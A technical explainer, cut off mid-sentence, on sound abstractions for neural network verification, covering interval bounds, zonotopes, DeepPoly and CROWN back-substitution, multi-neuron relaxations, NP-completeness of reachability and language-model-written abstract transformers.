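# When coarse abstractions of a neural network give sound safety guarantees

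## Soundness, completeness and abstraction

Neural network verification mathematically proves that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Testing cannot show this, since the set usually holds infinitely many inputs. Exact analysis can, but the computation it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the network, so most practical verifiers analyse a simpler abstraction of the network instead. Conclusions about the abstraction carry over to the network as long as the abstraction covers everything the network can do on those inputs. The abstraction may also include many behaviours that the network cannot produce, which makes the analysis less precise but does not invalidate the proof.

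### Networks and specifications

The basic object is the feed-forward ReLU network, a chain of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output layer usually skips the ReLU. A neuron is on when its sum is positive and off when its sum is negative. All the difficulty comes from neurons switching on and off, because the network reduces to a single linear function once we know which neurons are on.

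A specification states which inputs to consider and what must be true of their outputs. The most studied kind is local robustness. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every input whose coordinates each lie within δ of those of x. For an image of a handwritten 7, the specification covers every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most δ, and requires that "7" have the highest score on all of them. Equivalently, the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, must stay above zero.

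The other standard case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a size that was a concern for certified avionics hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory determine which of the 45 networks to use.

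A typical ACAS Xu specification covers a region of situations with the intruder directly ahead, and requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" there. Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues regard that as insufficient. The inputs are continuous, so the network can still fail at inputs between the simulated points, however many there are.

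### What each answer entitles one to believe

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the usual definitions. A verifier is sound if every specification for which it returns "holds" is true. It is complete if it returns "holds" for every true specification, given enough time. (Both definitions concern the network as a function on real numbers; rounding on real hardware is a separate problem.)

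Soundness and completeness are each trivial to get alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "holds" is complete. A less trivial example of the second kind is an attack program that searches for inputs the network misclassifies and returns "holds" when it finds none. Szász and colleagues point out that this method is complete, because the search cannot find a misclassified input if none exists. It isn't sound, because the search can miss one that does exist.

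A "holds" answer from a sound verifier justifies believing that the specification is true for every input it covers. The same answer from a program that is complete but not sound justifies very little. A "violated" answer requires less trust in the verifier, because the verifier can supply the offending input and anyone can run the network on it to check. After an "unknown" answer, the specification may be false, or it may be true but impossible to prove within the method's precision or time limit.

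Allowing this third answer, "unknown", makes it possible to build sound verifiers that need little computation. A program that had to settle every question correctly would have to solve the full problem, which is very hard in the worst case. The rules of the field's annual competition also favour "unknown" over a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and a penalty of 150 points for a wrong answer. A tool that guesses therefore gains points on average only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. When two tools disagree, the one that returned "violated" must supply an input that violates the specification.

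### Abstract interpretation

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) developed the theory of sound abstractions for ordinary computer programs, decades before it was applied to neural networks. The theory gives a way to derive facts about every run of a program from an approximate model of what the program does. Much of it deals with loops, which feed-forward networks don't have, so a single pass from input to output is enough to analyze them.

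Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, describe the form of abstraction that neural network verifiers use. It relates concrete sets, here sets of vectors of neuron values, to abstract elements, which are compact descriptions of such sets, for instance a pair of numbers that stands for an interval. An abstraction map α takes a concrete set to an abstract element, and a concretization map γ takes an abstract element to the full set of values it describes. The two must satisfy c ⊆ γ(α(c)) for every concrete set c, so applying α and then γ may add points but may not lose any. For example, if c is {−1, 0.5, 1} and the abstract elements are intervals, α(c) is the interval from −1 to 1, and γ(α(c)) is the set of all numbers in that interval, including the original three.

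Now let F be the true effect of one layer on a set of values, and let F# be the rule that carries abstract elements through that layer, its abstract transformer. The transformer is sound if, for every abstract element z,

F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z)).

The condition requires that applying the real layer to any value z describes gives a result inside what F#(z) describes. For a single ReLU applied to the interval [−1, 1], the true result is [0, 1]. A transformer that returns [0, 1] or [0, 5] satisfies the condition for this interval. One that returns [0, 0.9] violates it, because an input of 0.95 produces 0.95.

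The condition is useful because it composes. Suppose a network has two layers F₁ and F₂, and the input set X lies inside γ(z₀). Then F₁(X) lies inside F₁(γ(z₀)), since a larger set has a larger image. Because the first transformer is sound, F₁(γ(z₀)) lies inside γ(z₁), where z₁ = F₁#(z₀). Similarly, F₂(F₁(X)) lies inside F₂(γ(z₁)), which lies inside γ(F₂#(z₁)). The same argument extends to any number of layers. If the final set contains only outputs that the specification allows, the specification holds for the real network. It is therefore enough to prove each layer's rule sound once and then chain the rules together. However, any excess that one layer introduces is passed to the next, and it can grow from layer to layer.

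### A running example, and exactness

The smallest network that shows the problem has one input and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1].

For positive x the first neuron is on and the second is off, and for negative x the reverse, so f(x) is just the absolute value of x and its true output range is [0, 1]. Both neurons are unstable, which is to say on for some of the considered inputs and off for others. (The equations with which Katz and colleagues walk through their algorithm describe this same network, on inputs from 0 to 1.)

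Suppose a sound analysis reports that the output lies in [0, 2]. This proves that the output never exceeds 3, but not that it never exceeds 1.5, even though both are true. The abstraction includes 1.7, which would violate the 1.5 bound but which no input produces. Such a value is called a spurious counterexample. False alarms of this kind are also common in the analysis of ordinary software, where Patrick Cousot's web page *Abstract Interpretation* notes that undecidability rules out complete tools. Whether a ReLU network satisfies a linear specification, however, is decidable.

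An abstraction is exact when it gives the same bounds as the original, [0, 1] in this case. The literature on abstract interpretation often calls such an abstraction "complete", which is easily confused with completeness of a verifier. Neither property implies the other. A verifier can be complete even if it uses an inexact abstraction. For example, if it splits [−1, 1] at zero and analyses the halves separately, even crude interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] on each, because one neuron is always off in each half. Conversely, exact bounds on every output can leave a true specification unproved. If a network has two outputs that both equal x, the exact bounds on each are [−1, 1]. Those bounds alone do not rule out the first output exceeding the second by 2, although the two are always equal.

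The second difficulty has a standard workaround, which Szász and colleagues use in setting up the robustness problem. They add one more layer to the network that computes the difference between the correct class's score and each of the others. This makes the specification part of the network, so exact lower bounds on the differences decide whether the specification holds. Computing exact bounds must therefore be at least as hard as deciding specifications.

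### Why exact answers are expensive

The formal version of the question is reachability, the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has some input that satisfies given linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies others. If the output constraints describe the forbidden outputs, a "yes" means that the network violates the specification. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that reachability is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large class of search problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in all cases. The statement is right, but both halves of their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

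The first half has to show that a "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, but an input is a vector of real numbers, and they gave no argument that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each neuron is on or off, which turns each ReLU into linear constraints. If the guess is "on", the weighted sum must be at least zero and the neuron's value equals the sum; if it is "off", the sum must be at most zero and the value is zero. The result is a linear program, a system of linear inequalities, which can be solved in polynomial time.

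In the running example, we can check whether the output can reach 1.5 by solving four small linear programs, one for each on/off pattern of the two neurons. With the first neuron on and the second off, x lies in [0, 1] and the output is x. With the states reversed, x lies in [−1, 0] and the output is −x. With both on or both off, x must be 0. The output does not reach 1.5 in any of these cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so it has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, roughly 10⁹⁰. Finding one pattern that allows an unsafe output is enough to prove a violation, but proving that the specification holds requires excluding every pattern, individually or in groups. Sälzer and Lange also show, as a corollary, that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit.

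The second half shows hardness by translating 3SAT, a known hard problem, into a network. A 3SAT instance is a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or negated variables, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − x negates a variable, and 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) computes a clause, because it equals 1 if at least one of its three inputs is 1 and 0 if all are 0. The sum of the clause values equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies them all.

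The remaining trouble is that a network accepts 0.3 as readily as 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange observe that it lets through every number between 0 and 1. (Katz and colleagues later repaired this half in their own way.) The replacement computes

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. It is the running example again, shifted: the absolute value of x − ½, less a half. With an output constraint that sets this quantity to zero for each variable, the network reaches the required output if and only if the formula has a solution.

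*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that reachability under linear constraints remains NP-complete in low-precision arithmetic. The hardness construction also has a practical use. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark of 100 random 3SAT formulas encoded as ReLU networks, half of them satisfiable. Because the right answers are known in advance, the benchmark can expose an unsound verifier.

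NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues found that their program often had to fix the states of only about 10% of the neurons before bounds settled the rest. Even so, proving one specification on 41 networks took about 110 hours of computation in total, and the program timed out on the remaining four. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu questions. Larger networks are now the difficult ones. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust. For one of the six, the share was 14%.

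### Why resemblance is not enough

Distillation trains a small copy of a large network. The copy is easier to verify, but a proof about it need not hold for the original. Suppose the copy g is the running example, with its proven range of [0, 1], and that g agrees with the original network h at 201 test points spaced 0.01 apart from −1 to 1. Three more ReLU neurons are enough to give h a narrow spike between 0.50 and 0.51 that adds 2 to the output at x = 0.505 and nothing at any test point. The original then reaches 2.505, although g never exceeds 1. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about explanations computed on surrogate models, whose guarantees need not hold for the original.

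ACAS Xu is a less contrived example, since its networks are compressed copies of a lookup table. Katz and colleagues checked whether one of them, given a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", would always output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left". They found an input for which it output neither, and its advisory differed from the table's. A proof about the table would not have shown what the network does on that input.

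A copy becomes an abstraction once someone proves a bound on its error over the whole input set. If |h(x) − g(x)| ≤ d for every x in that set, then h(x) lies between g(x) − d and g(x) + d, so bounds on g, widened by d, are sound for h. In the example with the spike, d must be at least 2, so the range [0, 1] widens to at least [−2, 3].

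## Bounding a network with boxes, zonotopes and linear inequalities

A verifier's abstract domain is the family of shapes, such as boxes, that it uses to enclose sets of neuron values. Each domain needs its own abstract transformers for weighted sums and for ReLU. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) credits AI², a system by Gehr and colleagues, with the first use of abstract interpretation on neural networks.

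Each neuron's weighted sum has a lower bound l and an upper bound u. A ReLU is easy to bound when l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, because the neuron then stays on or off for the whole input set. It is harder to bound when l < 0 < u, in which case the neuron is called unstable. Zonotopes and linear bounds lose precision only at unstable neurons, while intervals also lose it in the weighted sums.

### Intervals

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each neuron its own lower and upper bound. It is convenient to store the box as a centre c and a radius r for each neuron. For a layer with weights W and constants b, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule as

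c′ = Wc + b, r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The rule is sound because an input that moves by at most rⱼ can shift a weighted sum by at most |wⱼ| rⱼ, and the worst case adds these shifts up. ReLU never decreases, so its rule is to apply it to both ends of the interval.

This method, interval bound propagation, takes as much computation as two forward passes through the network, according to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019). That is little enough to compute the bounds at every step of training, as *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) proposed.

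In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], both weighted sums range over [−1, 1] and both ReLUs over [0, 1], so the output bound is [0, 2]. Each step returns the smallest box it can, but the final bound is still loose because a box cannot represent the two neurons' dependence on the same input. An output of 2 would require both neurons to output 1, so x would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

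This loss also occurs in purely linear networks. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) analyzes two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, whose inputs vary by ε. The exact radius of the output is |W₂W₁|ε, but going layer by layer gives |W₂||W₁|ε. Without its ReLUs, the running example computes x + (−x), which is always 0, so the exact radius is 0, but the layerwise radius is 2. Boxes miss every cancellation between positive and negative weights, and a deep network has many such cancellations.

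### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of shared dependence by writing each neuron's value as a formula:

x = α₀ + α₁ε₁ + … + αₚεₚ, with every εᵢ in [−1, 1].

The εᵢ are called noise symbols, and different neurons can share them. The zonotope is the set of all joint values the neurons take as the symbols vary. The range of a single neuron is α₀ plus or minus the sum of the |αᵢ|.

Weighted sums are exact in this domain, because a weighted sum of such formulas is another such formula. In the matrix form that *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses, a layer with weights W and bias b maps a zonotope with coefficients M and centre v to one with coefficients WM and centre Wv + b. The sum x + (−x) is now ε₁ − ε₁ = 0.

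An unstable ReLU has no exact formula of this kind. DeepZ, the verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), replaces it with a band between two parallel lines:

y = λx + μ + μ·ε_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The lower edge of the band is λx. ReLU(x) never falls below it because λ lies between 0 and 1, so λx ≤ x for positive x and λx ≤ 0 for negative x. The upper edge, λx + 2μ, is the straight line joining the graph's endpoints at l and u. ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above that line. The position of y inside the band depends on x, but the rule uses a fresh noise symbol that allows any position. This can only add points, so the rule is sound.

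Other slopes between 0 and 1 also give sound bands, but Singh and colleagues chose this one because it minimizes the band's area. This heuristic is sensible but doesn't guarantee the tightest bound at the output. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that intervals have a single best ReLU rule, while richer shapes allow more and more rules, none of them better than the others everywhere.

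For the running example, set x = ε₁. Both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = ½ and μ = ¼:

ReLU(x) becomes ½ε₁ + ¼ + ¼ε₂
ReLU(−x) becomes −½ε₁ + ¼ + ¼ε₃

The zonotope gives each neuron the range [−½, 1], which is looser than the [0, 1] from intervals and includes negative values that a ReLU cannot output. But in the sum, the ε₁ terms cancel and leave ½ + ¼ε₂ + ¼ε₃, whose range of [0, 1] is exact and tighter than the interval bound.

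The ReLU rule takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols, and every unstable neuron adds one. The same holds in newer zonotope tools, such as the one in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026). Larger input regions make more neurons unstable, so the analysis becomes slower and less precise. Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a convolutional network of 34,688 hidden units. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness specifications at an average of 5 seconds each. At 0.2 it proved 79% in 7 seconds each, and at 0.3 only 37% in 17 seconds. These results are favourable because the network had been trained with the aim of making it provably robust. DeepZ was faster and much more precise than AI² on the network where the two were compared. Both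 use zonotopes, and the improvement came from replacing AI²'s generic ReLU rule with a better one.

### Linear bounds and back-substitution

The edges of a zonotope's band have to be parallel, which is why it dips below zero. DeepPoly, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, drops that restriction. It stores four things for each neuron: a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, and the two numbers l and u. For a weighted sum, both linear bounds are the sum itself, so nothing is lost. For an unstable ReLU with input x and output y, the bounds are

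y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) and y ≥ ax, for some a in [0, 1].

The upper bound is the same endpoint-to-endpoint line as before. The lower bound holds for the same reason that λx did. DeepPoly picks whichever value of a encloses the smaller area, which is a = 0 when u ≤ −l and a = 1 otherwise. Keeping both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x would be tighter, and the resulting triangle is the best convex relaxation of a single ReLU. But there would then be two lower bounds to choose from for each neuron at every later step, and the number of constraints could grow very quickly.

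The verifier turns these formulas into numbers by back-substitution. To bound an expression from above, it replaces each neuron with its upper-bound formula where the coefficient is positive and its lower-bound formula where the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs are left, then inserts their ranges. No replacement can lower the expression's value, so the final number is a sound upper bound. To compute a lower bound, the verifier swaps the upper-bound and lower-bound formulas.

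In the running example, the upper bound is ½(x + 1) + ½(−x + 1) = 1, and the lower bound with a = 0 for both neurons is 0 + 0 = 0, so the result is again [0, 1]. The x terms cancel only because the substitution goes back to the input. If a verifier inserted ranges straight after the ReLUs, the upper bound would again be 2.

This precision takes more computation than an interval pass. Bounding one layer requires a chain of matrix products through all the layers before it. The verifier repeats this for every layer in turn, because l and u must be computed before the ReLU bounds, so the number of products grows with the square of the depth.

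CROWN and its successors use the same inequalities but choose the slope a differently. Any a in [0, 1] is sound, but some choices give much looser bounds than others. With slopes a₁ and a₂ for the two neurons of the running example, the lower bound on the sum is (a₁ − a₂)x, whose minimum is −|a₁ − a₂|. Slopes of 1 and 0 give −1, while any two equal slopes give the exact value, 0.

Sometimes neither of DeepPoly's two choices of a, 0 and 1, gives a good lower bound. For example, ReLU(x) − ½x equals ½|x|, so it is never negative. (A ReLU network can compute the −½x term with a neuron that is always on.) Replacing ReLU(x) with its lower bound ax gives (a − ½)x, whose minimum on [−1, 1] is −½ for a = 0 or a = 1, but 0 for a = ½. DeepPoly's area rule chooses a for each neuron separately, whereas α-CROWN adjusts every a in the network to search for the best bound on the output quantity in the specification.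 The bound is sound even if the search stops early.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit to what optimizing *a* can achieve. It splits the looseness of such methods into two parts. Functional loss comes from replacing the ReLUs with linear bounds over some enclosing set, and geometric loss comes from that set being larger than the set of values the neurons actually take. For a box, the best *a* attains the true minimum, over the box, of any weighted sum of the layer's ReLU outputs. This removes all the functional loss but leaves the geometric loss from using a box.

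### Joint constraints on several neurons

The network that Singh and colleagues use to introduce DeepPoly illustrates this remaining loss. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1], and its first layer computes p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂. The sum ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) never exceeds 2. Intervals give an upper bound of 4, because p and q each range over [−2, 2]. Back-substitution gives the upper bound (½p + 1) + (½q + 1) = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. Zonotopes also give 3.

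No choice of a can help here, because a affects only the lower bounds on the ReLUs. The possible values of (p, q) fill only the diamond |p| + |q| ≤ 2, so p and q cannot both be 2. A method that relaxes each ReLU separately can't use this fact, because it has to allow for the whole square around the diamond.

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir et al., 2019) presents the k-ReLU framework, which relaxes k neurons of a layer together. It first uses an existing method such as DeepPoly to bound sums and differences of the neurons' inputs. For two neurons with inputs p and q, the eight bounds on ±p, ±q and ±p ± q recover the diamond. The framework then cuts the region these bounds define into one piece for each on/off pattern. Within a piece every ReLU is linear, so the input-output relation is exact. It then takes the convex hull of the pieces,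 the smallest convex set that contains them all.

For p and q, with outputs y₁ and y₂, the hull includes a constraint that no single-neuron relaxation implies:

2y₁ + 2y₂ − p − q ≤ 2.

Since 2·ReLU(p) − p = |p|, the constraint is the diamond written in linear terms. It gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + ½(p + q) = 1 + x₁, which is at most 2, the exact answer.

Relaxing k neurons jointly requires a convex hull of up to 2ᵏ pieces for each group, and the computation for a hull can itself grow exponentially with k. Singh and colleagues compute it directly only for k = 2 and 3. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the volume of the output box fell from 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with single-neuron relaxations to 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with triples. The box has ten dimensions, one for each digit, so its average side shrank by a factor of only about 5 with pairs and 8 with triples. This is still a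 large enough gain that it can easily decide whether a proof succeeds. PRIMA, a later system from the same research group, replaces the exact hulls with approximate ones that are faster to compute, so it can handle many overlapping groups of neurons.

Even so, joint constraints for every neuron can cost more than they save. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate them for only two or three neurons at a time, all from one layer. To choose the neurons, they adapt a heuristic that verifiers normally use to decide which neuron to split into its on and off cases. They added this to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, and ran 344 robustness queries on small MNIST networks with a limit of 235 minutes each:

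| Method for the initial bounds | Queries solved | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints for selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The averages cover different sets of queries, so the number of queries solved is a better guide. Selecting constraints did worse on one network, which includes multiplications and a softmax. It solved 29 of 36 queries there, while constraints for nearly all neurons solved all 36. Plain DeepPoly was usually the fastest on easy queries because its bounds were already enough to solve them.

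### Round input sets and larger networks

Boxes fit the usual robustness specification, in which every pixel may change by up to δ, but they are a poor fit when the specification limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, because the input set is then a ball. The smallest box around an n-dimensional ball of radius r has corners at distance √n · r from the centre, which is 28 times the radius for a 784-pixel MNIST image.

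An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, reduced this geometric loss by intersecting the box with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. But multiplying by a weight matrix generally tilts the ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN must then enclose the result in a new axis-aligned ellipsoid. If the tilted ellipsoid is long and thin, the enclosure is far too wide in the thin directions. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted set, representing it as the image of the previous layer's set under the weights, much as a zonotope is represented as the image of a cube. For a ball-shaped input set, this describes the first layer's weighted sums exactly, though later layers still carry the error introduced by earlier ReLUs. The method also optimizes the slopes and offsets of the linear bounds together, so that the bounds can benefit from the smaller set. Doing this directly would require a computationally demanding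 matrix constraint, so Chiu and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition that is easier to check on a GPU.

They report that verified accuracy, the share of test images both correctly classified and provably robust, improved by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods on five networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These networks had not been trained to limit how strongly their outputs react to input changes. SDP-CROWN works well on networks with such training, so the gain is largest where the older enclosures were weakest.

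Other recent work computes the same bounds faster. In a convolutional network, each neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer, so most coefficients in back-substitution are zero. The architecture determines which ones are zero, regardless of the weights or the input region. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a system that works out this pattern once per architecture and generates a GPU program to reuse for every later query. In exact arithmetic, the program provably computes the same bounds as the general method.

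Scepter ran DeepPoly on the image classifiers ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and VGG-16, with 13.6 million. None of the other DeepPoly implementations in the comparison completed a network with more than about 968,000 neurons. Scepter was on average 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, a leading library for such bounds, on the networks that both could finish. Zonotopes scaled less well, probably because each layer has to carry all the noise symbols that earlier layers created. The largest network on which Scepter completed DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, had 558,000 neurons.

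A verifier can finish analyzing a 13.6-million-neuron network without proving anything useful about it, because the bounds may still be too loose. Greater speed helps a verifier prove more properties mainly when it divides the input region into many small parts and bounds each one. Using this procedure with a limit of 25 seconds per property, Scepter proved all 80 stability properties of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone, while auto_LiRPA proved 12.

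### Transformers written by language models

Every new activation function needs its own transformer for each domain, and a single mistake makes the verifier unsound. Gu and colleagues had language models write these transformers as rules in a small specialized programming language, given a description of the function and the domain. A checker repairs or discards malformed proposals. The rest go to Z3, an automated solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, which searches for an abstract element and a point inside it whose true output lies outside the rule's bounds. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the rule is sound for every abstract element, which testing could not establish.

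One example from Gu and colleagues is HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and a straight line in between. For inputs from l < −3 to u > 3, one language model proposed the line from (l, 0) to (u, 1) as both the lower and the upper bound. With l = −4 and u = 4, this line is 0.875 at x = 3, where the function is already 1, so the upper bound fails. The system scores a proposal by how far the function falls outside the bounds at sampled points, and gives the model the score and the counterexamples for its next attempt. The score is used only to guide the search, since acceptance depends on the solver. Gu and colleagues also prove that the search ends with a sound rule if each round lowers the score by at least a fixed amount. But a language model may not achieve that, and in practice the system stops after a set number of attempts.

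GPT-5, the strongest of the four models tested in 2025, wrote a sound HardSigmoid rule without counterexamples. Its rules were as precise as human-written ones where those existed. On a HardTanh network, for example, either rule was enough to prove 95% of the correctly classified MNIST images robust to pixel changes of up to 0.005. A sound rule is not always useful, though. On a network with the ELU activation, the new rule was enough to prove only 14% robust.

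Z3 could not handle the smooth functions GELU, ELU and sigmoid, so Gu and colleagues checked those rules by hand. Their stated GELU rule contains an error. They take the interval bounds from the function's values at l and u because they treat GELU as monotonic, but it falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it rises. On the interval [−3, 1], the rule therefore gives a lower bound of about −0.004, which is above the true minimum of about −0.17. The linear bounds in the same rule do not have this problem. Human review missed this simple error, which is a good reason to extend the automatic check to smooth functions.

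One can also search only among outputs that are sound by construction, which removes the need to check candidates one by one. In *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2026) derive a family of sound outputs for an operation, described by a few adjustable parameters, and use gradients to look for a precise one. They apply the principle behind optimizing a to many domains and operations. Their experiments do not yet include neural networks, but on ordinary programs the search reached the most precise results up to 3.2 times as fast as existing methods.

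## Where exact answers are lost, and networks for which coarse bounds suffice

Better slopes and joint constraints tighten the bounds on a given network, but several theorems establish limits on how far they can do so, and some of these limits are discouraging. The limits matter less when the developer can choose the network, because many different networks compute nearly the same function and some are far easier to bound than others. Training can favor the easier ones, but so far the resulting networks have been much less accurate than ordinary ones.

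### The best relaxation of a single neuron

The tightest convex relaxation of a single unstable ReLU is the triangle formed by y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and the line joining the graph's endpoints. No method that relaxes each ReLU separately, in terms of its own weighted sum, can therefore give tighter bounds than using the triangle for every unstable ReLU and solving the resulting linear program exactly. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN.

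Instead of relaxing the ReLU equations, a verifier can drop them and penalize violations. Any choice of penalty weights gives a valid lower bound, and the calculation uses no triangles. But Salman and colleagues also proved that the best weights give exactly the same bound as the triangles.

To find out how much this matters in practice, they computed the best triangle bounds for a range of networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives bounds on the robust error of three MNIST classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under at least one allowed change. The exact solver had a time limit of one hour, so its lower and upper bounds are not always equal.

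| How the network was trained | Radius | Exact solver, lower bound | Exact solver, upper bound | Best triangle bound | Fast approximation to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.02 | 10.2% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On relaxed bounds | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

How far even the best triangle bound falls from the exact answer depends heavily on the network. For the network trained on adversarial examples, the exact solver proved that at most 34.4% of the images are vulnerable, while the best triangle bound guaranteed at most 61.6%. Solving the relaxation perfectly improved on the fast method by about 10 percentage points but still left a gap of at least 27 points to the true figure. The last network had been trained to minimize an upper bound on its own worst-case loss, computed with a relaxation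 of this kind, and its triangle bounds came within 3 points of the truth.

### The maximum of two numbers

Rewriting a network with loose bounds as another that computes the same function cannot always make the bounds exact. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no ReLU network computing a function as simple as the maximum of two numbers has exact bounds under relaxations of single neurons.

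The obvious network for the maximum computes max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). With both inputs in [0, 1], the difference x − y ranges over [−1, 1], so the upper edge of the triangle is ½(x − y) + ½. Adding y gives ½(x + y) + ½, which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum never exceeds 1. The more symmetric formula ½(x + y) + ½ReLU(x − y) + ½ReLU(y − x) also gives 3/2.

The theorem states that every finite ReLU network that computes the maximum, however deep, has inexact triangle bounds on at least one box. The proof begins at a point on the diagonal x = y with a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. Such a point exists because the network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. Within the neighbourhood, every switching neuron depends only on x − y. A weighted sum of such neurons can be replaced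 by a linear term plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y) without loosening the triangle bounds. Repeating this layer by layer reduces the network to one ReLU and a linear term. The only network of that form that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y), whose bounds are inexact. The original network's bounds were no tighter, so they are inexact too.

On a square box of side s centred on the line x = y, the upper bound for y + ReLU(x − y) is too high by s/2, so shrinking the box reduces the error only in proportion to s.

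Grouping neurons as k-ReLU does is no help here, because the network has only one unstable neuron. Relaxing that neuron together with y does help. On the unit square, ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y because x is at most 1, and adding y to both sides gives the exact upper bound of 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) work through this case in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* and extend it to the maximum of any number of inputs by taking the maximum of two at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) had already used the idea in a practical verifier, relaxing each neuron over all its inputs jointly instead of over their weighted sum. The fast version of that verifier outperformed the strongest possible algorithm restricted to triangle relaxations.

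### A barrier for every layer-by-layer relaxation

The natural next step is to relax all the neurons of a layer together, as tightly as a convex set allows. Mao and colleagues proved that even this is not enough. Their example has two inputs, each in [−1, 1], and a first layer

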